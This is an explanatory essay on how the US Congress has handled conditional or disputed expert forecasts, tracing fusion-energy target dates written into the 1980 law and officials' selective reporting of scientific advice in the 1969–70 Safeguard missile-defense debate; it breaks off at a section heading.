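# How Legislatures Have Used Disputed Forecasts About New Technologies

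## What Congress receives when experts disagree about a technology

Legislatures often have to fund, regulate or ban a technology while the people who understand it best still disagree about whether it will work, when, and how much damage it might do. The United States Congress has faced this problem with fusion power, missile defense and genetic engineering, and now faces it with advanced artificial intelligence. Few members of Congress are scientists, so they depend on other people's forecasts. By the time a forecast becomes a law or a budget line, several groups have shortened it, selected parts of it or used it for their own purposes. This history raises the questions of where in the process people distort forecasts and what kind of institution reduces the distortion.

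### What a forecast contains

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a useful machine, material or process. For a lawmaker, a forecast needs to describe an event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it happened. It also needs a date or a probability, and preferably both, since "by 2040" means little without a likelihood. It must also state the conditions under which the prediction holds.

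A conditional forecast is a prediction that holds only if a stated condition is met. Congress already uses one every year. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which supplies its budget estimates, projects deficits ten years ahead on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Congress will change some of those laws, and the projection gives members a baseline for comparing those changes, not a plain prediction of future deficits.

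Forecasts also differ in whether they address feasibility, timing or harm. A feasibility forecast concerns whether a device can work to some stated standard, and one successful demonstration can show that it can. Timing depends on money and staff as well as physics, so an honest timing forecast is nearly always conditional. Harm depends on who uses the technology and with what precautions, and a correct warning may look false afterwards because lawmakers acted on it. An expert can be confident about one of these and unsure about another, and much confusion starts when a listener takes "it can work" to mean "it will work soon".

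In an invented example, a federal energy agency asks nine engineers when a new drill could reach rock hot enough to run a power plant almost anywhere. Their median answer is a 50 percent chance of a working pilot plant by 2040 if the program receives $400 million a year, and a 10 percent chance if it stays at its current $100 million. Two expect the steel casing to fail in the heat and put the chance below 5 percent at any level of funding. One worries about small earthquakes near towns.

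Most members of Congress would want to know how likely the plant is, and the engineers have not told them. The answer depends on how likely Congress is to fully fund the program. If the chance of full funding is one in four, and the program otherwise stays at $100 million, the overall probability is 0.25 × 50 percent plus 0.75 × 10 percent, or 20 percent. The engineers can estimate the plant's chances at each funding level, but they have no special knowledge of which level Congress will choose.

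### From the expert to the appropriation

The agency that commissions such a forecast often runs the program too. The National Research Council warned forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with a stake in how others interpret it. The way forecasters pool opinions can also hide a dispute. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed while advising the Air Force, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the other answers and revise their own over several rounds. Organizers take the median of the final answers. Anonymity keeps one forceful participant from swaying the rest, but some researchers think the push for consensus suppresses valuable information. In the drilling example, the median would still be 50 percent if the two skeptics had answered 40. A member who sees only the median cannot tell whether the panel has mild doubts or two of its engineers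 think the whole design will fail.

Next, a House or Senate committee decides whom to hear. Hearings are the main formal way committees collect information early in policymaking, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers members' research questions. Witnesses can testify at a Senate hearing only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they are free to invite witnesses with only one, according to CRS's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). An older CRS checklist for Senate staff, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2009), advises them to choose witnesses together with committee leaders, "issue leaders" and executive branch officials, so an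 administration can have a say in who assesses its own program.

Since the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, the minority members of a House committee have had the right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing; before that they relied on custom. They rarely invoke the right formally, because the majority usually agrees to their witnesses in negotiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). The Senate has a similar rule, which does not cover its Appropriations Committee. These rules protect the minority party rather than minority expert opinion, so if both parties favor a technology, nobody may call the experts who doubt it.

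For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Executive branch officials made up a quarter of the witnesses. Universities and think tanks together supplied about 8 percent, slightly less than corporations. Committees called more officials, universities and think tanks when they had no bill before them. When they were considering a specific bill, they invited more trade associations, labor unions and membership groups, whose testimony helps members judge the bill's political prospects and build a case for it. An expert who doubts a forecast therefore has the best chance of being called to testify before there is a bill, when the fewest people are paying attention.

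A witness at a hearing submits a written statement, summarizes it aloud and takes questions. House rules entitle each member to five minutes with each witness, but committees usually apply the five minutes to a whole panel, according to an archived guide, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. A conditional probability is easy to include in a written statement but hard to explain in a five-minute exchange with a member who wants to know whether the technology will work. Members also sometimes use the time to grandstand. *Scientists in Congress*, a study by Ban, Park and You of hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018, found that both parties do this more when they question research witnesses, especially those from think tanks and on polarized issues. Committees can improve on this by seating opposing experts on one panel, or by ordering the witnesses so that one can answer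 another. Even then, nobody has to record exactly what the experts disagreed about.

If the committee approves a bill, it normally sends it to the full chamber with a written report that explains the bill and the case for it. Staff write this report after the committee has decided, and they can easily reduce the nine engineers' views to "experts expect a pilot plant by 2040". A careful drafter might keep the condition about funding, which would help readers but bind nobody. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, does not treat legislative history as legislation when it interprets spending laws, so the intent of Congress has to come from the words of the act.

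Congress then uses two kinds of law, written by different committees. An authorization sets up a program and its goals, and may state how much Congress can spend on it. An appropriation provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that the committees that write authorizations give the appropriators guidance on funding, either as a dollar figure or as "such sums as are necessary". In the drilling example, an authorization might set a national goal of a pilot plant by 2040 and authorize $400 million a year to reach it. Congress included a similar target date in a 1980 law on fusion power.

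The appropriators may then provide less than the authorized sum, or nothing. Saturno notes that they can do this even when the authorization reads "not less than" a certain amount. Suppose they provide $150 million a year. The 50 percent estimate depended on a condition that no longer holds, and the engineers' own estimate for a program of roughly that size is much nearer 10 percent. Yet the date stays in the law, because a shortage of money does not by itself repeal an agency's legal duties. If there is no plant by 2040, someone reading the statute may conclude that the engineers were too optimistic, although most of them had expected failure at that level of spending.

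Many programs go through this process repeatedly. In 1965 the director of the Bureau of the Budget told a joint committee that about 95 percent of programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War. Twenty years later, nearly a third of the budget depended on laws that Congress had to renew every year. Annual renewal lets committees ask what became of last year's forecast, and it also lets agencies replace that forecast with a new one.

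### Why Congress depended on the executive branch

In the early 1960s the weak point in this process was the supply of experts. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, the federal government paid for little of the country's basic research before World War II but for more than half of it from the early 1950s. The scientists who ran or advised federal research programs mostly answered to the president, who also had a science advisory committee and, by 1963, an Office of Science and Technology. Congress did not create its first committees specifically responsible for science until 1958 and 1959. In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the moon, and the House Committee on Science and Astronautics had to oversee one of the largest technical projects in history.

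Its chairman, Representative George Miller of California, described the difficulty at a 1963 hearing, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Miller said that members were not scientists and had to "take a great deal on faith". They were not "the rubber stamps" of the administration and had a duty to make some independent judgments, he said, but they lacked the executive's facilities and resources to do so. Miller was a Democrat, like the president, so his complaint was not partisan. Representative James Fulton, a Pennsylvania Republican, spoke next. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) recounts his objection that the Bureau of the Budget, an executive office that members relied on for information, offered no scientific judgment of the relative worth of programs.

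Senator Edward Bartlett, a Democrat from Alaska, said in a speech on August 13, 1963, that congressional committees judging requests for research money far too often relied on the testimony of the people who had conceived the program, "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved it (Congressional Record, 1963). He noted that Congress had appropriated $900 million for research and development fifteen years earlier, $3.4 billion ten years earlier and $14.5 billion the previous year.

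Bartlett gave no count of such witnesses, and later research does not supply one. The figures of Ban and colleagues confirm that executive officials have been the largest single group of witnesses, but an affiliation does not show whether a witness stood to gain from the program under discussion. Hearing from a program's creators also has value, since they may know its problems better than anyone. When Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony, officials and researchers used proportionally the most. In an average testimony of about 1,900 words, however, an official used only about 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen, and the count does not measure accuracy. Bartlett's complaint is strongest when a committee hears only from a program's sponsors, because the committee then has no way to tell which of their assumptions other experts would reject.

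Bartlett proposed a small Congressional Office of Science and Technology, with three or four professionals for each chamber, modeled on the nonpartisan lawyers who already helped members draft bills. These generalists would keep a register of specialists for committees to consult. They could have found the two engineers who doubted the casing, but probably could not have weighed those engineers' calculations against the other seven's. The bill went to committee and never reached the Senate floor.

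Congress had help from GAO, then the General Accounting Office, which tracked the government's use of public money, and from CRS, then the Legislative Reference Service, which answered members' questions. Neither could match the scientific staff of the executive agencies. In October 1963 a House subcommittee under Representative Emilio Daddario of Connecticut began hearings on what to do about this. Daddario pointed out to the first witness, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, that the Academy had always worked closely with the executive branch but had no such relationship with Congress. Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, told the subcommittee that the executive branch's activities had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with them.

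The subcommittee's 1964 staff study found no consensus on a new advisory body. It recommended making more use of the Academy and hiring technically trained people for the committees and the Legislative Reference Service. Congress did not vote to create its own advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1972.

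## How a fusion forecast that depended on funding became a date in law

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. On Earth, engineers have to heat the fuel to about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit and hold it together long enough for the nuclei to collide. Since the late 1960s they have mostly tried to do this in tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers developed by Soviet scientists and wrapped in magnetic coils. The US government began paying for secret fusion research in 1951 and declassified it in 1957. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for CRS, follows the program from then on through the reports of the committees that funded it.

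Those committees dealt with three milestones that are easy to confuse. Researchers show scientific feasibility, or breakeven, when a device produces as much fusion power as it takes to sustain the reaction. They show engineering feasibility with a larger reactor that tests the components of a power station. The last milestone is a demonstration plant, a prototype power station big enough for companies to learn from it how to build commercial ones.

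### A date that kept moving

In 1967 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the House–Senate committee that oversaw nuclear programs, said it believed researchers could demonstrate the feasibility of fusion within 10 to 11 years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the program, had set itself the same target. The Joint Committee had also approved a plan to double the fusion budget between fiscal 1968 and fiscal 1973, but it withdrew its approval in 1968, citing tight budgets. The appropriation rose from $26 million to $40 million over those five years, an increase of about 15 percent after inflation. At hearings in 1971 the Commission gave 1980 as a possible date for demonstrating feasibility, assuming adequate funding, and Congress responded by providing more money than the administration had requested.

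By 1974 the argument had shifted to when a demonstration plant could be ready. The Commission told Congress that this could not happen before the late 1990s, later than the mid-1990s date in earlier estimates. The Joint Committee authorized more money and told the agency to speed up. Two years later the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the program, reported that the plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The Joint Committee found "this slippage to be unacceptable", directed the agency to aim for the late 1990s again and added funds to the authorization. For fiscal 1977 Congress appropriated $312 million, about 8 percent more than the administration had requested.

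By Rowberg's account, the agency had worked out what a plant in the late 1990s would cost, and the administration then chose a smaller budget and a slower pace. Much of the delay was therefore a budget decision. The committee treated it as a failure to keep to a schedule, and the word "slippage" suggests that the research had gone badly.

### Five budgets and five dates

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976) gave no single date for fusion power. The agency's planners, under Stephen Dean, reasoned that others would ultimately decide how much the country needed fusion, what priority it had and how much money it got, so the program needed several plans. They drew up five, called Logics, and estimated detailed costs for four of them up to the opening of the first demonstration plant.

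| Path | How the program would spend | First demonstration plant | Budget for fiscal 1981 | Total from fiscal 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | An arbitrary steady level, to build basic understanding | Possibly never | – | – |
| Logic II | Growing budgets, with new projects waiting for money | 2005 | $390 million | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited budgets, with many problems tackled at once | 1998 | $650 million | $15.5 billion |
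| Logic IV | New projects as soon as the need is clear | 1993 | $910 million | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met at once | 1990 | $1.6 billion | $20.1 billion |

All amounts are in 1978 dollars. Going faster did not cost much more overall, except in the crash program. Logic IV was cheaper overall than Logic II because the government would pay the program's running costs for twelve fewer years, but it was much more expensive in any one year, and Congress appropriates one year at a time.

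The dates also depended on technical results. With Logic III's budgets, a tokamak plant would open in 1998 if a technical review in 1979 found roughly what the planners expected. If the results were better, the date was 1995, and if they were worse, 2005. If they were poor enough, the planners would reconsider in 1982, and they gave no date for that case. The agency could aim at the same dates with less money if it accepted more risk, by starting each machine before the previous one was shown to work. The planners admitted that they could not say how total risk differed between the five paths. They stated their conditions openly, but because they attached no probability to any date, a member of Congress could not learn from the plan whether 1998 was likely even with full funding.

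In 1979 the House Science and Technology Committee asked the Energy Department, which by then ran the fusion program, for budgets that would produce a demonstration plant in 1995 or in 2000. The department estimated $12.1 billion in 1981 dollars for the 1995 date, with annual spending rising above $1 billion, and $11.9 billion for the 2000 date, with annual spending peaking at $700 million. Because the totals were almost the same, the five-year difference depended on how much Congress would spend at the peak. Rowberg thinks the high annual figures were probably the main reason officials did not choose the faster schedule.

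### From a schedule to a statute

Early in 1980, a year after the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil supplies, Representative Mike McCormack of Washington proposed putting the schedule into law. His first bill required the department to finish a large Engineering Test Facility by 1987. The department opposed the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

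Two groups of experts reviewed the program that year. The House Science and Technology Committee's own advisory panel, led by Robert Hirsch of Exxon, thought that companies could be selling fusion power before 2000 if the country soon made "a national commitment" to it, a much vaguer condition than $700 million a year. Hirsch had started the work on the 1976 plan as a government official, so the committee was hearing from one of the people behind the forecast it was trying to judge. Senator Bartlett had complained of the same problem in 1963.

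The Energy Department's panel, led by Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, thought breakeven was near and the country was ready to explore the engineering of fusion power, according to *Tokamak ready for engineering test* (Physics Today, 1980). But the panel also wrote that nobody could yet be sure that a safe, environmentally acceptable and economically attractive reactor was possible. It found the Engineering Test Facility "too ambitious", with a high risk of failure, and proposed a more modest Fusion Engineering Device, to be built during the 1980s for about $1 billion at most. It said that nobody could yet specify how many steps lay between a test facility and a commercial reactor, which meant that the date of a commercial reactor was also unknown.

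The day after the panel released its report, the House restored $21 million of the $23 million that its Appropriations Committee had cut from the president's fusion request. Members quoted the report at length, at times passionately, during the debate, although Physics Today could not tell whether the report had changed the outcome.

The final bill was a compromise between McCormack's and Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts's. Congress adopted the Buchsbaum panel's Fusion Engineering Device, with a 1990 deadline that the department considered reasonable, but left out the panel's doubt about what would follow the device. President Carter signed the bill on October 7, 1980. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century".

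In the Act's findings, Congress declared that progress in fusion was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It added that a faster program would require a 25 percent budget increase in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983, and a doubling of the budget within seven years. The forecast thus depended on funding, but Congress put that condition in the findings and wrote the goal separately, with no provision for a later date if the increases did not arrive. It also did not authorize the increases. For fiscal 1981, the Act authorized whatever sums the annual authorization law provided, and it allowed the department to sign contracts only as far as appropriations permitted.

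The claim about technical barriers went well beyond what the Buchsbaum panel had found. More money could get the next machine built sooner, but the panel's members did not think that, even with more money, anyone could know in 1980 which design would make a good power station, or whether any would. They had also advised that the engineering program would not need major increases until about 1983 or 1984, when results from the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, then under construction at Princeton, could guide the design. Congress wanted the fusion budget to grow by a quarter in 1982, before those results were due.

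The goal then lost its qualifications as people repeated it. Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, gave the year 2000 and mentioned "considerable confidence" that researchers could achieve a controlled fusion reaction, but left out the budget increases. Congress had defined the demonstration plant as one that need not compete on price with other sources of energy. Yet *Prospects for practical fusion power*, a conference paper from the group Fusion Power Associates, quoted the Act as calling for a "commercial demonstration plant", though the word "commercial" is not in that clause of the law. The paper's abstract also repeated the Buchsbaum panel's praise without its doubts. By 1983 Congress's auditors were describing the plant as one that would show fusion was economically viable. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United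 States Fusion Program*, recalled that the Act called for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the law gives no total.

### The money does not come

The Act soon lost its political backing. President Reagan took office in January 1981, proclaimed the energy crisis over and set out to balance the budget. Two House members asked GAO what had become of the law, and its 1983 report, *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act*, compared the budgets Congress had envisioned with the actual ones. For fiscal 1983 the Act implied $616 million. The shortfall began in the executive branch, where the Energy Department asked the president's budget office for $532 million and the president then asked Congress for $444 million. Congress was providing $466 million, slightly more than the president requested but 24 percent less than the Act implied.

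The department had already given up the schedule. It told GAO that it no longer planned to build either the Fusion Engineering Device or the demonstration plant. Instead, it would build one intermediate reactor sometime after 1988 and expected private companies to take over from there. Industry representatives, including the fusion manager at the Electric Power Research Institute, said that companies would not commit large sums until a prototype showed fusion to be commercially feasible. The department had still not submitted the management plan, including risk assessments, that Congress had required by January 1982. GAO asked the department to submit it and to explain the new strategy.

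GAO also found that a lack of money had left a technical problem unsolved. Fusion reactors bombard their own walls with neutrons, and engineers did not know which materials could survive this. The department had halted construction of a facility in Washington State that could have tested materials in three to five years. Its head of energy research estimated that collecting the same data on an existing, smaller machine would take 500 to 2,000 years.

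In 1984 the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Magnetic fusion energy research and development* reported a new expert panel's conclusion that the Act's goals "cannot now be met". The panel found substantial progress in physics but said that budgets had ruled out the engineering work. But the House Appropriations Committee noted the same year that the Secretary of Energy had put commercial fusion 40 to 50 years away, and expressed concern about committing vast sums for so long. It also observed that fusion was at an earlier stage "than was predicted for this time 10 years ago". Neither remark, as quoted in Physics Today's *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (1984), mentions that the predictions had depended on spending.

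That committee wanted to cut $64 million from the president's $483 million request for fiscal 1985. A subcommittee of the House Science and Technology Committee, which wrote the authorization, wanted to add $9.2 million. The final cut was $43 million, and the department postponed its breakeven experiments, planned for 1986, by at least two years. The division between authorization and appropriation mattered as much as any view of the science, because McCormack's committee had set the goal but had no power to provide the money.

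The department's plans then did not reach the Act's goal. The Energy Research Advisory Board (1986) noted that the latest plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype demonstration plant. In 1989 Congress remarked that the date for commercial fusion kept moving further away, and Rowberg found no explicit target date in congressional reports after the late 1980s. Individual members still used target dates. Senator Johnston's 1993 bill aimed for a demonstration reactor by 2025 (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 1993). OTA reviewed the program for Congress in 1987 and 1995.

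Johnston's date came from another conditional forecast. In 1990 a committee had advised the Energy Department to aim for a demonstration plant in 2025, assuming that the department built a new test machine and that the fusion budget rose from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal 1996. The department adopted 2025 and kept it until 1995. It never built the test machine, and for fiscal 1996 Congress provided $244 million, 39 percent of what the committee had assumed. Congress told the department to emphasize basic science, and according to Dean the department's advisers then drew up a program with no target date.

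Rowberg describes the fiscal 1996 decision as a 40 percent cut, but his budget table shows a smaller one. The appropriation was 33 percent below the request of $366 million and 34 percent below the previous year's $373 million. The House and Senate bills, at $229 million and $225 million, would have made cuts closer to 40 percent.

### Was the forecast wrong?

No US demonstration plant was running in 2000. The simplest explanation is that the experts were too optimistic, and parts of the record support it. The 1967 target for feasibility passed without a breakeven experiment, even though the budget had grown to about six times its 1968 level by fiscal 1978, adjusted for inflation. But most of that growth came after 1973, so the researchers had little time to use it.

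The Princeton reactor is a better test, because Congress paid for it. In 1976 the planners expected it to start work in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982. Congress had authorized it at $215 million, and GAO put the cost at $314 million, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. Delays and overruns of this size are ordinary for a new kind of machine. But the physics was harder than expected. Officials in 1983 expected the reactor to reach breakeven in 1986. At the end of the 1990s, according to Rowberg, the largest tokamaks in the world had produced about 0.6 units of fusion power for each unit of heating power. Dean describes this generation of machines as "approximating" breakeven, which is generous for a ratio of 0.6. Budget cuts delayed the Princeton experiments but do not explain why their results fell short.

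The evidence suggests that the forecast for 2000 failed because it depended on levels of spending that the government never reached. Rowberg's table shows that the government spent about $4.5 billion, in 1978 dollars, on magnetic fusion from fiscal 1978 through fiscal 1998. Logic III, the path to a plant in 1998, required $15.5 billion over the same years. The fiscal 1981 appropriation was roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars, less than even Logic II called for. In the 1980s the program looked most like Logic I, which the planners had warned might never lead to a power station, so what they wrote held up rather well.

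This defense has limits, because advocates can always say that a date would have held with enough money, and nobody can prove them wrong. Dean, who led the planning in 1976 and later became president of Fusion Power Associates, thinks that if the government had built the test machine of the early 1990s, researchers would probably have produced a self-heating plasma by 2004. He may be right, but he was not neutral. Rowberg, who had no such stake, says only that with full funding, feasibility "might have been proven" and a demonstration plant was possible. Congress can protect itself against untestable promises by asking for forecasts about intermediate steps that it intends to fund. The forecast for the Princeton reactor was one, and the reactor's results should have made Congress doubt the dates for the larger machines.

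Congress may never have taken the date literally. Committees had for years described fusion as a distant prospect. In 1975, for example, the House Appropriations Committee supported fusion and solar power although the payoff was "in the distant future". Rowberg concludes that Congress recognized how long the work would take and judged the program more on its science than on short-term goals. On this view, the authorizing committees used the year 2000 as a starting position in bargaining for larger budgets from the White House and the appropriators. The Joint Committee's history fits this view, since the committee responded to each delay by insisting on the earlier date and adding money. So does the bargaining over the 1980 bill, in which McCormack moved from a large facility in 1987 to a smaller one in 1990.

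But the claim that the date was a tactic to attract money is an inference from behavior. The committee reports that Rowberg quotes contain no such admission, and members may have voted for the Act for different reasons. If the date was a tactic, it worked badly. The executive branch ignored it in fiscal 1982 and 1983, and in 1984, after the money had failed to arrive, the appropriators used the old predictions as a reason to cut the program's funding.

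The explanations are compatible. The experts were somewhat too optimistic about physics, the government never provided the funding they had made a condition of their forecast, and some members of Congress probably knew that the date was unlikely to be met. The damage came from writing the date into the law's goal and the funding condition into its preamble. Congress could instead have told the department to aim for 2000 if appropriations reached a stated level by 1988, and to report a revised date each year if they did not. The appropriators in 1984 would then have had something besides a broken promise to judge the program against.

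### Newer target dates

Congress has since set another fusion deadline, though a looser one. The Energy Act of 2020 created a program that pays private fusion companies only after they reach agreed technical milestones. Its stated purpose is to support technologies that will allow companies to build full-scale fusion systems with significantly better performance within ten years (by the end of 2030). Congress left the Energy Department to define the improvement, and the deadline does not require a working power station. Paying by milestone limits the cost of a bad forecast, because a company that misses its target does not get paid.

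Private companies now set the most ambitious dates. In 2023 Helion, a company in Washington State, agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant scheduled to start in 2028, and aimed to reach at least 50 megawatts after a year of operation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced in December 2024 that it would build a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia and deliver power in the early 2030s. That plan depends on SPARC, a smaller tokamak that the company first has to use to show it can get more power out of the fuel than it puts in. Both companies gave dates without probabilities. An investor who doubts such a date can demand a larger share of the company, but a legislator has no equally simple way to account for that doubt.

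The Energy Department published its own *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* in October 2025, with the aim of bringing commercial fusion power to the grid by the mid-2030s. The department said openly that it was not committing to any particular level of funding and that future money would depend on appropriations. Unlike the planners in 1976, it did not calculate how much later fusion plants would arrive if Congress provided less.

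## How rival calculations and selectively reported advice shaped the 1969 missile defense debate

The fusion planners published their assumptions, so Congress could compare them with later budgets. Claims about missile defense were harder to check because much of the expert advice was confidential and officials chose which parts to describe in public. During the 1969–70 debate, senators had to invite several advisers to testify to learn what they had concluded.

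The debate was about Safeguard, a system that President Nixon proposed in March 1969. Its radars would track incoming warheads, and nuclear-armed interceptors would destroy them. Long-range Spartan interceptors would meet the warheads above the atmosphere, and short-range Sprints would attack any that got through.

### Why the purpose moved from cities to silos

Safeguard reused the equipment of an earlier system, Sentinel, which Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had announced in September 1967. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010), a history based on the Nixon archives, describes Sentinel as a thin defense against the few simple missiles that American officials expected China to build. Ten of Sentinel's fifteen sites were to be in major urban areas. The system was a compromise between McNamara, who thought a heavy defense against the Soviet Union would be futile, and President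 Johnson, who feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM [antiballistic missile] gap."

Residents of Seattle, Detroit and Chicago protested against putting nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, according to *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989), an official history. Five scientists in Chicago warned that a site would make the city a Soviet target and that a warhead might explode by accident. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on Sentinel in February 1969. His deputy, David Packard, then gave Nixon four options: a heavy defense of 25 cities, Sentinel as planned, much the same equipment placed around missile fields, or no system at all.

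Nixon announced a plan for up to twelve missile defense sites, the first two of which would protect Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. The United States kept about 1,000 Minutemen in underground silos, ready to retaliate against a Soviet attack. Defending them was meant to discourage a Soviet first strike without making Moscow think the United States was preparing one. The full system would also protect the population against a light Chinese attack or an accidental launch. But Nixon acknowledged that even the heaviest defense he had considered could not prevent catastrophic casualties in an all-out Soviet attack.

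Opponents saw the new purpose as a way out of a political problem, a view expressed in *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned against the system. Archival records partly support this view. Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that people with "at least two fundamentally different views" had united behind the plan. Some wanted only to protect the missiles, while others hoped for a first step toward defending cities against the Soviet Union. Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn later warned that the administration could no longer present the deployment as research, with "the ultimate purpose the one most congenial to the speaker and his audience".

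After the change of purpose, Congress needed new forecasts of whether the Soviet Union could destroy most of the Minutemen by the mid-1970s and whether Safeguard would save enough of them to matter. The equipment was poorly suited to protecting the Minutemen. Each site depended on one large radar, which was tolerable against a handful of Chinese missiles, but a Soviet planner could aim at the radar first.

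### What officials told Congress about the experts

Selective reporting had begun with McNamara's speech in 1967. Earlier that year he had invited all the former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to give Johnson their views. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, a study of scientific advice by the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), everyone at the meeting opposed deployment except John Foster, the research director at the time. In the speech McNamara named seven of these men and said they had advised against a system to protect the population from a Soviet attack. He did not say that six of the seven also opposed the system he was announcing, which was meant to defend against China, so a listener could easily have concluded that he was following their advice.

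Some of the advisers then went to Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opponents of the system in 1968, as was its usual practice at the time. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee, which began hearing the former advisers in March 1969. They argued that even Chinese missiles could get through the defense and that building it could start a new arms race. Primack and von Hippel, who sympathized with them, note that the critics relied increasingly on the technical argument, apparently hoping it would persuade members of any political leaning. The critics were therefore also selective about what they emphasized, but they made their case in public, where opponents could answer it.

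Fulbright told Laird on March 21 that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon doubted the system, and asked him to name independent scientists who supported it. Laird sent a list of eight. Gore invited four of them, and one, Detlev Bronk, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three testified in favor of Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections. The physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner wanted it as a step toward a heavy defense of the population, a mission Nixon had rejected. Gordon MacDonald, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, would accept only a very limited deployment, combined with research on a system better suited to defending missiles. Gore said this was close to the position of Donald Hornig, Johnson's former science adviser, who had just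 testified against the plan.

Almost all the other members of MacDonald's committee disagreed with him and thought the deployment senseless, but the administration had asked them to keep their views confidential. Meanwhile, White House staff were looking for more supporters. Spinardi found that, in April, Kissinger sent a colleague a list of scientists "who probably favor the ABM" under a title that described their views as unbiased.

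Packard, who had directed the administration's review, also failed to show that outsiders had shaped it. When Fulbright asked which independent scientists he had spoken to, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who ran the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Two days later Panofsky testified that he had taken no part in the review and had talked with Packard for about half an hour after they met by chance at an airport. He then explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise. Packard also promised a list of the scientists he had consulted. The list included the Science Advisory Committee, but the Pentagon admitted in answer to written questions that it had consulted the committee three days after Nixon announced his decision.

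A year later, the administration asked for money for more sites, and Foster told the senators about a panel he had chosen himself. He said he had included opponents of Safeguard, told everyone to put politics aside, and asked only whether the components would do the job the Pentagon wanted. He testified that the panel's report "said that this equipment will do the job". When the senators asked to see the report, they learned it was confidential.

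Two of the panel's members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore to object. Each had chaired the Science Advisory Committee's group on strategic weapons. Goldberger said that the panel had not endorsed the Pentagon's arguments for expansion. Drell wrote that Foster's remarks "indicate that we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". When called to testify, Goldberger described the deployment as "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any direction.

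The Pentagon released the report in July 1970. The panel, named for its chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, believed that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman than the proposed phase of Safeguard, and it had reached no consensus about the defense against China. Foster had asked the panel a narrow question, whether the equipment would work, and presented the answer as support for the program. Senators could not see the difference while the report was secret. Foster could have argued that the panel's preference for a better design did not mean this one would fail. Drell went further than the panel, saying that no analysis he knew of justified expanding Safeguard if its main purpose was to defend Minuteman.

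### A withheld report on a supersonic airliner

Missile defense involved real military secrets, but the administration also withheld advice about a commercial aircraft. In 1969 Nixon asked a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin to review the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying companies to develop. The panel recommended that the government withdraw its support. When Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin tried to get the report, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, refused to release it. He wrote in April 1970 that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the program. Primack and von Hippel conclude that DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss.

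The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the report on behalf of the executive director of Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club's Washington representative. The White House released it in August 1971, five months after Congress had stopped funding the airliner. Congress had therefore reached the same conclusion as the panel without having its reasoning. In the Safeguard case, senators learned the advisers' reasoning earlier because the advisers were willing to testify.

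### How many missiles would survive

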